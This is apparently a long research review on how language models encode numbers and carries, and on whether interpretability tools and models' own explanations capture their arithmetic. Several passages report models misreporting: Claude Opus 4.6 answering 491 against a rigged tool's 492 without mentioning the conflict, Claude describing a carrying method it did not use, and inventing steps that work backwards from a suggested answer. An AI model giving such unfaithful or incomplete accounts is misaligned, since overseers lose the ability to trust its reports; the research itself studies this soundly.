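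The model relies heavily on a rotation, as in the Clock algorithm, but uses it to compare two numbers instead of adding them. Gurnee and colleagues first tried patching and probes alone, with little success, because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The learned features showed them which quantities to look for. They warn that describing a computation geometrically takes a lot of research time and is much harder for concepts less familiar than a count.

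### How similar are the codes in different models?

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They measured which frequencies are strongest in the vectors that represent numbers at the input, and the top 63 were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the highest cutoff with perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little. But other tokens didn't show the same agreement, so the similarity is specific to numbers.

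They also built a probe that models each number as a combination of sine waves, and trained it on sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. It was right more than 90% of the time on numbers not in the training data, in most layers of the six models they tested. A probe trained on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B usually worked on other layers too, except the first and last. Probes trained only on artificial sums did poorly on ordinary sentences, which is a reason for caution about results from bare sums, including those of Kantamneni and Tegmark.

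Long numbers take up several tokens, and the activation at the last token contains information about the earlier ones. The probe recovered the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy, much better than the tuned lens did. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. An explanation of a single activation may therefore be unable to give the full value of a very long number, however good the tool is.

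Štefánik and colleagues also shifted activations towards the sine-wave code for the correct answer when a model was about to make a mistake. This corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division. The researchers had to supply the correct answer, so the experiment shows that later layers can use this code, but not that the model already had the answer.

### Carrying

Some models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, split every number into single digits. They write the answer from left to right, so they have to know what to carry into a column before they have written any of the digits to its right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this with 10,000 problems in which Qwen3-4B had to add three ten-digit numbers. They describe the amount coming from the right as a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

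Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right add up to 14 and 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds column itself adds up to 5, so the digit is 6.

In the last layer, activations cluster by output digit and, within each cluster, separate by carry. Activations with the same column sum form a path from one digit's cluster to the next as the carry grows. Their position along the path changes smoothly with Φ, which suggests the model represents the carry as a graded amount before converting it to a whole number.

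Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down. Mistakes should then be most common when Φ is just below or just above a whole number. They found this pattern, and an error with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fitted it fairly well (R² = 0.80). With an error of this size, the model would almost never get the carry wrong at Φ = 1.51, but at Φ = 1.98 it would carry 2 instead of 1 about a third of the time.

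The smooth paths come from two-dimensional maps of the activations, which can distort distances. The researchers got better evidence by pushing an activation along the line between two neighbouring carries. The model switched to the other digit, and activations near the boundary needed a smaller push. The researchers looked mainly at the last layer and did not identify the circuit that computes the carry.

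In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) offer the simpler explanation that models look only one column ahead. When a model adds two numbers with random digits, the next column leaves the carry uncertain only if its digits add up to 9, which happens 10% of the time. With three numbers, the carry is uncertain for sums of 8, 9, 18 and 19, which occur 20% of the time. This fits their finding that looking one column ahead works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more.

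The two explanations may describe the same limitation. Wen and colleagues attribute the error in Φ partly to attention spread over a long input and to limited precision in the activations. But when a model adds three numbers with random digits, the columns beyond the next one together contribute a standard deviation of 0.05 to Φ. A model that used the next column and assumed an average value for the rest would therefore make errors of exactly the size Wen and colleagues estimated. The match could be a coincidence, but it means the pattern of mistakes alone doesn't show that the model uses the more distant columns.

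### The same number in text and in a picture

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma4-12B-it additions and subtractions either as text or as an image of the same text. For each combination of operation and format, they looked for directions along which swapping the values of two activations would also swap the answers. They used activations from layer 43 of 48, just before the model starts to write. Swapping values along 22 directions produced the intended answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

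Directions learned from text had only part of this effect on images, and vice versa. On average, they kept 53.2% of it when the operation was the same, and 91.4% after a single rotation and a change of scale. The model therefore arranges numbers relative to each other in the same way for text and images, but along different directions. A decoder trained only on activations from text might misread a number from an image.

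Gemma also splits numbers into digits, so at this point it is about to write only the first digit of the answer. Nine of the 22 directions affect which digit it writes next. The other 13 have no direct effect on that choice, but they still contain the number. Juan and colleagues used these 13 to identify a number among 20 candidates that they had not used to align the directions, and were right 75.5% of the time.

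They then set the nine directions to one answer, such as 52, and the other 13 to an answer with the same first digit, such as 57. The model still wrote 5 first, but in 77.6% of cases its preferred next digit came from the second answer (7 in this example). It had therefore worked out the whole number before writing any of it. The logit lens could not use these 13 directions to tell 52 from 57, because it relies on the model's output vectors, which ignore them. A second model, Ministral-3-14B, gave similar results.

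These experiments also show that the number helix applies less well to Gemma than to Llama-3.1-8B. The 11 directions closest to pure sine waves achieved 23% of the full effect on the answer in Gemma and 84% in Llama. This is compatible with the finding that number codes are nearly universal, because that finding came mainly from numbers that models read, in families that store numbers up to 999 as single tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark had expected models that split numbers into digits to need additional methods. But Gemma and Llama also differ in size, design and training, so the comparison can't show whether the way they split numbers causes the difference.

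## Why do verbal explanations lose precision on numbers?

A whole number below 100 takes fewer than 7 bits, so an explanation of several hundred tokens has plenty of room for it. If the explanation still gives a vague or wrong number, the activation may lack the exact value, the tool may be unable to read it, or training may do little to reward stating it.

### How a good score can hide a lost digit

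Suppose an activation represents the number 46 on a number helix, and an NLA's verbalizer writes only that the number is in the forties. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of any model.

If the reconstructor assumes the middle of the range, it rebuilds the activation for 44.5, which is 1.5 too low. On the circle of period 100, where each unit takes up 3.6°, this is an error of 5.4°. On the circle of period 10, where each unit takes up 36°, it is an error of 54°. Two points on a circle of radius 1 that are an angle θ apart have a squared distance of

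2 − 2 cos θ

This error is about 0.009 for the circle of period 100 and 0.82 for the circle of period 10. Always guessing the centre of the circle, without knowing the number, would give an error of 1. The explanation therefore preserves the number's rough size almost perfectly but conveys hardly anything about its last digit.

If an explanation specifies only that a number is in the forties, a reconstructor that minimises squared error outputs the average of the activations for 40 to 49. This average differs from the activation for 44.5, because on each of the three circles with short periods, the ten numbers average to the centre.

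| Period of the circle | Squared error for 46 if rebuilt as 44.5 | Squared error for 46 if rebuilt as the average of 40 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.62 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

How much this lowers the reconstruction score, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), depends on how much of the activation's variance the circles hold. If each held 1%, the vague explanation would score only about 0.03 lower than an exact one. The rest of the score would depend on topic, grammar and everything else the activation represents. A reader can't tell from an FVE of 0.70 whether the missing 30% includes exact numbers.

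Training may also do little to reward a verbalizer for getting a digit right some of the time. Suppose it states the last digit correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine digits. The reconstructor should then move only part of the way from the centre towards the stated digit, and the share of the circle's variance that it recovers is

((10p − 1) / 9)²

A random guess (p = 0.1) recovers none of the circle's variance, a digit that is right half the time recovers 20%, and one that is right 90% of the time recovers 79%. The curve is almost flat near the start, so improving from 10% to 20% correct recovers only about 1% of the circle's variance. If the circle holds 1% of the total variance, this adds roughly 0.0001 to the FVE. Other differences between sampled explanations could easily hide such a small gain. A verbalizer that starts out unreliable with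 digits might therefore stay that way, though this is a hypothesis that researchers have not observed in training.

### Numbers in NLA explanations

No one seems to have systematically measured how often NLA explanations get numbers wrong. The accuracy figures from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't separate numbers from other details. Anthropic notes that invented details are easy to catch by checking them against the original text. This works for a number in the prompt, but not for one the model computed along the way, which is usually the number a reader of an arithmetic explanation wants.

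In one informal test, outside researchers gave about 900 competition problems for school students to Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B and had them answer immediately, without written working. The researchers then applied Anthropic's released NLAs to the last activation before the answer. The explanations often identified the type of problem but seldom restated it with the right numbers. They frequently included the model's answer, but usually among other candidates and with nothing to single it out.

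For example, one problem asked how many bottles of water 12 boys and 3 scout leaders need if each person needs 3. Gemma correctly answered 45, and the explanation included 15, the number of people, but not the addition that produces it. Another problem involved three two-digit primes that sum to 53. The explanation contained two of them, 13 and 17, but also 19 and "17 + 11". Gemma gave a wrong answer, which the explanation didn't mention.

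The researchers also changed only the key number in a problem. The Qwen NLA's reconstructions differed between problems but hardly reflected this change, as one would expect if the text preserves the topic but loses the quantity. But on the competition problems, this NLA matched the activations less well than a single constant vector would have, so the result may be weak evidence about better NLAs.

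Some answers may also have been missing because the model had not computed them yet. Linear probes predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time from the last layer. At the layer the NLA reads, they did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. The researchers had little data for these probes and consider the result tentative.

### Right digits in the wrong multiplication

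Another experimenter used the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to study multiplication. Qwen writes its answers one digit at a time, and it correctly gave 168 for 7 × 24. The NLA's explanations contained different problems: 9 × 12 = 108 for the activation that produced the "1", 2 × 8 = 16 for the "6", and 12 × 14 = 168 for the "8".

Each of these examples has the right digit in the right place. Across all the problems the experimenter tried, the digit matched Qwen's 90.5% of the time, compared with 15% after shuffling. The stated products were often wrong even for the invented problems. A judge who compared the explanations with the prompt would mark them as false, but they convey which digit Qwen is about to write.

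It is less clear whether the final digit came from the activation. A linear probe on the same layer (layer 20) predicted it only 50.8% of the time. The verbalizer might be using information that a linear probe can't extract, or it might be finishing the multiplication itself. Patching experiments by another researcher suggest that layer 20 is too early for the final digit. Replacing activations there with those from another problem rarely produced that problem's answer, but the effect increased sharply between layers 22 and 24.

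In 137 cases where Qwen wrote a wrong digit, the explanation pointed to that digit 88 times and to the correct one only once. A verbalizer that solved the problems correctly by itself would have pointed mostly to the correct digits. But the verbalizer started as a copy of Qwen, so it could have made the same mistakes independently.

The experimenter then changed the digit in the explanations and replaced Qwen's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. Qwen wrote the intended digit only about 5% of the time. Even a correct explanation would fail this test if layer 20 has little control over the digit, so the low rate may not be evidence against the explanations.

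In a more encouraging case from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve a simple problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to the output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus was still reading the problem, and they contributed more than a feature for "ends in 92" when Opus gave its answer. These labels give the last two digits exactly but omit the hundreds, unlike a description such as "in the forties", which gives only the approximate size. The graph also shows that the precomputed answer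 influenced what Opus wrote, which the NLA explanation alone could not show.

### Numbers in the Jacobian lens

In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the J-lens readout in the middle layers contained "forty", along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". The J-lens doesn't try to reconstruct activations, so a weak reconstruction reward can't explain this imprecision.

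This list alone doesn't show whether the model's count was exactly 40 or only about 40. Tokens with similar J-lens vectors receive similar scores. On the number helix, 30 and 50 share 40's position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, while 39 and 41 are close to it in size. If the J-lens vectors for numbers are arranged in a similar way, an exact count of 40 could produce the same list as a count that is uncertain by a few characters. Real uncertainty is also plausible, since probes on the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't recover an exact character count either.

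Swaps between concepts worked worst for number words, which were also the most weakly present before the swap, as measured by the cosine similarity between the activation and each concept's J-lens vector. The J-lens researchers suggest this may be because the model calculates with small integers outside the J-space, or because its working representation of them doesn't line up with the vectors for number tokens.

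A swap based on a number representation found without the J-lens, such as a fitted helix, could help show whether the model has a shared representation that the J-lens fails to match or handles small integers in separate, specialised circuits. If one such swap changed the answers to several different questions about a number, the model would have a shared representation. If it affected only one kind of calculation, separate circuits would be more likely.

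### Counting without number words

Models can also use a number without any sign of it in the J-lens readout. The researchers gave Sonnet passages with lines of limited length and set one of three tasks: to continue the text with suitable line breaks, to state the character count, or to give the first letter of that count written as a word. During each task, they swapped every number in the forties for the number 20 higher. For one passage, the results were as follows:

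| Task | Number tokens near the top of the readout | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line break at about the right column | Unchanged |
| State the count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the count's first letter | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

In all eleven passages, number tokens rarely appeared when the model only had to break lines, and they appeared most often when it had to do something further with the count. The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

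The swap should have turned 46 into 66, but the model answered 65. The question about the first letter can't reveal an error like this, because every number in the sixties begins with S.

The unchanged line break is also weaker evidence than it seems, because swapping two numbers' J-lens vectors barely changes an activation that contains neither. The model's correct line breaks are more informative, since its readouts contained no numbers. The model may represent the character count along a curve, like the one Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

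The count can be put into words, because the model outputs it when asked. But the model apparently converts the count into a reportable form only when a task requires it, so a J-lens readout without numbers is poor evidence that a model isn't keeping count.

### Exact intermediate results

In another example, the J-lens recovered every number exactly. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly with 49. They tracked the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 at the last token. None of these values appeared in roughly the first third of the layers. On a layer scale from 0 to 100, the value 21 reached the top of the readout at about layer 71, and 42 followed about eight layers later. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers.

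The order could have been a coincidence, or the lens might have detected each value only after the model had finished using it. The researchers therefore used activation patching to find the depths at which the values affect the calculation, and these matched the depths at which the values appeared in the readout. This is good evidence that the model computed 21, then 42, then 49. As with 3² − 2, the readout doesn't show the operations that produced these values.

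The J-lens may do well here because the model needs each result for the next step, as in the question about the first letter. All three results are also small whole numbers, and the lens can only output numbers that have their own token. But these reasons don't explain why number words did so badly in the swaps, where the model also had to calculate with the number it was given. A number the model has just computed may be easier to detect than one it has only read. The two experiments also differ in the model and in whether the numbers were written as digits or words, so the published results don't establish the reason.

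### What probes recover from the same kind of activation

When an explanation leaves out a number, probes can show whether the activation contained it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied three-digit additions such as 652 + 185 in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that writes one digit at a time. They saved the activation x at the equals sign and trained probes to predict the first digit of the answer, the hundreds.

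One of their probes assumes that digits lie on a circle. It uses two learned directions, w₁ and w₂, to project the activation onto a plane, then converts the resulting angle into a digit:

θ = atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x), digit = 10θ / 2π

In the last few layers, this probe predicted the model's own digit with about 92% accuracy, as did a small neural network and a classifier with a separate direction for each digit. A straight-line probe, which places all ten digits along one line, failed at every layer. On a circle, 9 is next to 0, so no single direction puts the digits in order. A researcher who had tried only the straight-line probe might have concluded that the model's layers didn't encode the digit.

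The researchers then trained the same kinds of probe to predict the correct digit, whether or not the model was going to write it. These probes were over 90% accurate, even though the model got this digit wrong in half of the 800 problems. By comparing the two predictions, the researchers could tell whether the model was about to make a mistake. Most of these error detectors were over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. On school mathematics problems with written working, accuracy was between 80% and 90%.

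A probe could do the addition itself instead of reading the model's result. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the two input numbers from layer 5, and these were right 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the digit. But probes could read the correct sum only from much later layers. If they were adding the inputs themselves, they should have found the sum at layer 5 too. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the probes weren't adding, because about 560 training problems may be too few for a probe to learn addition. The researchers think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result, and they don't claim that the model has a clean copy of the right answer.

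These results show that an activation can contain the correct digit even when the model outputs the wrong one, and that a small probe can read it. They don't show that the activation contains the exact sum, because the first of three digits gives only a number's rough size. Štefánik and colleagues' probe, which identified whole numbers in ordinary sentences, is better evidence for exact values. Nobody has tested an NLA on either set of activations. The closest comparison is the informal one on Qwen's multiplication, where the explanations did better than a linear probe.

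Probes also have an easier task. A researcher chooses the quantity in advance and trains the probe on the right answers, with the full penalty for every wrong digit. A probe with ten possible outputs can't give a vague answer like "in the forties" or describe the topic of the text instead. An NLA has to select what to mention with no indication that the reader cares about a number.

### Vague descriptions of numeric functions

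The describer can also lose detail when it has unlimited access to what it describes. Schwettmann and colleagues tested this in 2023 with FIND, a benchmark of functions with known definitions, including numeric ones. Language models with access to the functions described them in words or code, and some could first choose inputs and observe the outputs. The descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details, such as a part of the range where it behaves differently.

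FIND involved no activations or reconstruction scores, and the models could have stated the missing details in a sentence. They left them out because of how they explored the functions and selected what to report. Something similar could affect automatic descriptions of neurons and features, which are based on only a limited sample of examples. A feature that responds to character counts from 35 to 55 might be labeled "medium line length". However, the FIND result comes from 2023 language models, and current ones may be considerably more thorough.

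### Finding the source of a wrong number

A wrong number in an explanation is best compared first with the model's output. Levy and Geva (2025) observe in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models often get single digits wrong, so an explanation that is off by exactly 100 may accurately report the model's own mistake. Scoring explanations only against the correct answer would count this as an error by the explanation tool.

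If the number in an explanation matches neither the model's output nor the correct answer, a probe on the same activation can help find the cause. Suppose the explanation gives 45, but the model writes 46 and the probe also decodes 46. The activation contained the value, and either the verbalizer failed to read it or training rewarded reporting it too little. Training a second NLA with extra weight on the directions that represent numbers would distinguish these possibilities. If its numbers became accurate, the original training objective would be the main cause of the error; otherwise, the verbalizer probably couldn't read the value.

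If suitable probes also fail, the tool may be reading the wrong layer or position, as the tests on Gemma's competition answers suggest. Trying later layers is then more useful than asking for a better explanation. For the J-lens, the comparison should cover number tokens as well as number words, and include a task that makes the model report the value. In the line-breaking experiment, the readouts did not show the count, and only changing the task revealed that the model could state it.

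## Do models describe their own arithmetic correctly?

The easiest way to get a verbal explanation of a model's calculation is to ask the model. Researchers tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 using two paths, one for the rough sum and one for the exact last digit. They first asked it for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. They then asked how it got that, and it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When they traced the computation behind the 95 in this conversation, they found the same two paths as for the bare sum.

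The reply describes a valid way to add 36 and 59, but a reader could not tell from its wording that the model had added the numbers differently.

### Why adding and explaining are separate skills

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason. The model learns to explain maths by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it has to learn to do maths in its head without any such guidance. The training objective allows the two to come apart. For each token x_t in a training text, the model's loss is

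−log p(x_t | all earlier tokens)

which is small if the model gave that token a high probability. Suppose the text is "36 + 59 = 95" and the model gives "95" a probability of 0.9. The loss is about 0.1 whether the model carried a 1 or combined two parallel paths. If the text is a schoolbook's explanation of the same sum, the loss is lowest when the model predicts "carry the 1", because that is what people write. A model that predicted a description of its own two paths would have a higher loss, since hardly any text explains addition that way. Neither text rewards the model for matching its explanation to its method.

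### What one case can show

This exchange shows that a model can get a sum right and describe its method wrongly, but not how often this happens, because the researchers published the model's own account of its method for only one sum. They had more evidence about the method itself. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in astronomical tables and academic references. In one reference, the model used it to predict that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

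That account is partly right. Adding 6 and 9 to get the final 5 matches the last-digit path, but the researchers found nothing that matches carrying the 1. Anthropic cautions that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so a carrying step could exist in the part it misses. The model's reply would still be incomplete, because it leaves out the rough sum.

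"How did you get that?" is also ambiguous, because the person asking may want to know what caused the answer or what justifies it. Carrying the 1 is a good justification, so the explanation is adequate for someone who only wants to check the sum, but it is a false account of how the model computed it.

### Training on the results of experiments

If ordinary text rewards the wrong explanation, researchers can train a model on explanations that come from experiments on the model itself. In their study of self-explanation, Li and colleagues did this for three kinds of question. The loss had the same form as before, but the target text came from an interpretability method:

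- **Features:** The explainer receives a feature's direction in place of a word and has to describe which inputs activate it. The correct answers are existing labels for SAE features, which a language model wrote from examples.
- **Activation patching:** The explainer has to predict whether a particular patch will change the target model's answer, and what the new answer will be. The researchers ran each intervention to find out.
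- **Deleted input:** The target model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer has to predict the answer without the hint, and the researchers again ran the model to check.

The feature labels are the least reliable of these targets. When the researchers reviewed 100 descriptions with the lowest possible score, they attributed 43.5% to poor labels and about 27% to clear mistakes by the explainer. For the other two kinds of question, they measured the correct answer directly.

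The target model never changes, and a separate copy of it learns to explain. "Self-explanation" therefore means that a trained copy explains the original. To count as correct in the following results, an explainer had to predict both whether the answer would change and what it would be:

| Experiment | Target model | Trained copy of the target | Other trained model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
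| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Deleted hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Deleted hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, so the advantage can't be due to one model being the better explainer. Training also made a large difference. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but the answer changed in about two-thirds.

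Li and colleagues did not test arithmetic, and their questions were about the outcome of a single change. A model may be able to predict that outcome without information about its own procedure. For example, just by doing the new sum, it could correctly predict that replacing 59 with 58 would change its answer from 95 to 94.

### Privileged access or a familiar format

Li and colleagues interpret the advantage as privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on its own internals in a way that other models can't. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own kind of vectors, while a different model must first learn to translate them. On this account, the self-explainer benefits from an input in a familiar format rather than from a special ability to inspect itself. Singh and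 colleagues make this argument briefly and did not test it on trained self-explainers.

The results on feature descriptions support them. Here the target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the explainers also had to describe whole activations, which were not part of their training:

| Explainer | Agreement with feature labels (out of 100) | Correlation score for whole activations | Similarity of its activations to the target's |
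|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 0.50 | Same model |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 0.49 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after alignment | 74.1 | 0.34 | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 0.21 | 0.1% |

Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target model, explained the target as well as the target's own copy did. The much larger 70B model scored only 0.13 on whole activations, but 0.34 after the researchers fitted a linear map between its activations and the target's. Li and colleagues themselves conclude that similar activations lead to better explanations. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to call this privileged access.

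A familiar format explains the other results less well. When the researchers withheld the activation in the patching experiment, Qwen still predicted 59.9% of its own results correctly, more than Llama did with the activation. In the experiment with deleted hints, the explainers saw only text, so they had no vectors to translate. Their advantage in that experiment may come from self-simulation, in which the explainer works out what it would answer and reports that. Singh and colleagues discuss this possibility for an earlier study by Binder and colleagues, in which models learned to predict their own behaviour. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation can give a model information an outside observer lacks, but don't count it as introspection in the strong sense.

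One proposed standard for a model's reports about itself has two requirements. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone, and the model must represent something about its own processing, such as "I guessed this answer". The second requirement is called second-order computation. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length might usually be right, but it would fail the second requirement because it would only be reacting to the length.

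Experiments by Singh and colleagues show that a correct self-report can be misleading. They retested the claim that models notice when a researcher implants a thought in their activations, and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with sushi. Gemma-3-27B never reported an implanted thought in ordinary trials. It reported one in 10.9% of trials with a real implant, but in 48.5% of trials with only such a prompt. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B correctly reported implants more often, but they also failed to distinguish them reliably from prompts. The models may have noticed that something was unusual without detecting a change to their activations. These findings don't directly undermine the results of Li and colleagues, because Singh and colleagues deliberately tested models without special training.

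Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between products such as flats or refrigerators for 100 imaginary people. Each person was assigned random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, but the training examples contained only the choices. When the researchers asked the model for the weights, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights that governed its choices, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o without this training. Training the model on accurate self-reports raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.74 for people whose weights had not appeared in those reports.

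A model can therefore learn to report, at least approximately, quantities that affect its decisions. But it may be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences instead of observing how it decides. The quantities it reports also stay the same across many choices, while the rough sum for 36 + 59 exists only during one calculation.

### How to separate the explanations

Repeating the patching experiment with a close relative of the target as the explainer could test the argument about a familiar format. Li and colleagues used close relatives only for feature descriptions. The informative cases would be those where the two models respond differently to the same intervention. If the relative predicted the target's responses as well as the target's own copy did, a familiar format would be enough to explain the copy's advantage. If the copy still did better, having the target's own weights would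 help in some way beyond providing a familiar format.

Self-simulation could also produce that result. To rule it out, researchers would need to test a computation that the model can't recreate by rereading the prompt. For example, they could weaken Claude's rough-sum path during some additions, keep only the cases where the answer stays correct, and ask Claude how it got the answer. A model that redid the sum or repeated a textbook method would give the same explanation with or without the change. If Claude's explanations changed to match the weakened path, it would have some access to the computation that produced its answer.

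An accurate description without such a change would be weaker evidence, because newer models may have been trained on text about Claude's two paths and could be repeating what researchers wrote.

Explanations that changed correctly would not be enough to satisfy Singh and colleagues' second requirement. The state behind the report would also have to cover different kinds of disturbance, and the model would have to use that state elsewhere, for instance to express less confidence in an answer.

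### Steps that carry out the calculation

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce that answer. When a model writes out its steps before answering, it computes each step from text that includes the earlier ones. "Carry the 1" can then be part of the calculation, because the digits that follow may depend on it.

Dalton (2026, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*) studied written arithmetic steps in three successive versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The first version had learned from example responses, the second also from preferences between responses, and the final one also from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Dalton gave each version 384 additions of two-, four- and six-digit numbers to do twice, once with only the answer and once with written steps.

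Only the final version became significantly more accurate when it wrote out its steps. It gained 6.2 percentage points, which was not significantly more than the first version gained. The 6.2-point figure excludes almost a quarter of the final version's problems, where at least one response didn't finish. Dalton also gave each version the steps that the others had written. All three were most accurate with the final version's steps, and they did about equally well when given steps from the same version. The later training therefore seems to have improved how the model writes steps more than how it uses them, though the versions may sometimes have just copied an answer from the steps they were given.

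Linear probes could read the carries from activations about equally well in the first and final versions. Changing a carry inside the model was much harder. Dalton tested this with pairs of problems in which a different carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. Swapping a learned part of the activation produced the expected answer in 1.6% of cases for the first version and 12.5% for the final one. Replacing whole activations at selected positions never produced it in 64 attempts. The model may not use the information the probes found, or the interventions may have targeted the wrong part of the computation.

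Blocking the model's attention to a written carry had clearer effects. When Dalton blocked only the statement that applied the carry, the digit in that column changed about as often as when he blocked a random statement, perhaps because the model could still find the carry in the line before. When he also blocked that line, the final version changed the digit significantly more often than when he blocked two random statements. For the first version, the difference was within the margin of uncertainty. Blocking both lines disturbed other digits too, so the effect can't be due to the carry alone.

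Relying more on written steps didn't always improve results. Blocking statements about carries in a fixed text changed the second version's predictions more than the first's, but the second version was not correspondingly more accurate. In subtraction, the versions differed less in how much they relied on statements about borrowing.

A model can also invent steps when it writes them before the answer. Anthropic found that when Claude wrote out how to get the square root of 0.64, its features included the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When the prompt suggested an answer to a hard problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to it.

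## How much of a model's computation do verbal explanations leave out?

Researchers have traced the sum 36 + 59 through a model and found two parallel paths, but the trace covers one short prompt and may miss part of the computation even there. Nobody can give a single percentage for how much of a model remains unexplained, because there is no agreed unit for counting computation. Researchers have measured several other quantities instead, and a method can score well on one and badly on another.

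### Four measures and why they disagree

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how closely a reconstruction matches an activation. It gives more weight to directions that vary a lot, even if the model hardly uses them.

Prediction quality gives a better idea of whether the missing part matters. Researchers put the reconstruction in place of the original activation, let the model continue and observe how much its loss rises. They often report the share of the loss recovered:

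(L_zero − L_rec) / (L_zero − L_orig)

Here L_orig is the model's normal loss, L_rec is its loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these were 2.0, 2.2 and 10.0, the reconstruction would recover 97.5%. Even with a score this high, the small rise in loss can cancel out much of a model's training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, cites a result by Gao and colleagues (2024), who inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. The loss rose as much as it would have if GPT-4 had been trained with 90% less computing power.

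Researchers can count how many neurons or features have accurate descriptions. The count depends on how strict the test of accuracy is, and it gives a feature that rarely matters the same weight as one the model uses constantly.

Researchers can also ask how much of a particular output they can trace back through a chain of causes inside the model. This comes closest to what people usually mean by explaining a computation. But each trace applies to one prompt, so it can't give a figure for the whole model.

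An invented example shows how much the four measures can differ. Suppose an activation has ten independent parts. Nine have a variance of 11 each and the tenth has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 100. The tenth part is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model answers "yes" if it is +1 and "no" if it is −1. The other nine don't affect the answer.

| Measure | Explanation of the nine large parts | Explanation of the small part |
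|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | 99% | 1% |
| Original answer kept when the reconstruction replaces the activation | 50% | 100% |
| Parts with an accurate description | 90% | 10% |
| Causes of the answer traced | 0% | 100% |

With the small part fixed at its average of 0, the model gives the same answer every time, so its 50% accuracy is no better than chance.

Claude shows a milder version of this pattern, since the J-space component of a concept vector holds only 6–7% of the variance but largely determines whether the model can name the concept. This may be partly because later components amplify it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment that fed single directions into the next layer's feed-forward network and measured the size of the output. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced up to about ten times as much output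 as random directions, while the directions that individual neurons write to produced about as much as random ones. This is only a rough guide, because each direction normally arrives with many others.

A model can also lose a specific ability while its average prediction quality barely changes. The same researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best pass J-lens vectors from one position to another. The most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads. But the rate at which the model reported an implanted thought fell from 54% to 9%.

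### How much the Jacobian lens captures

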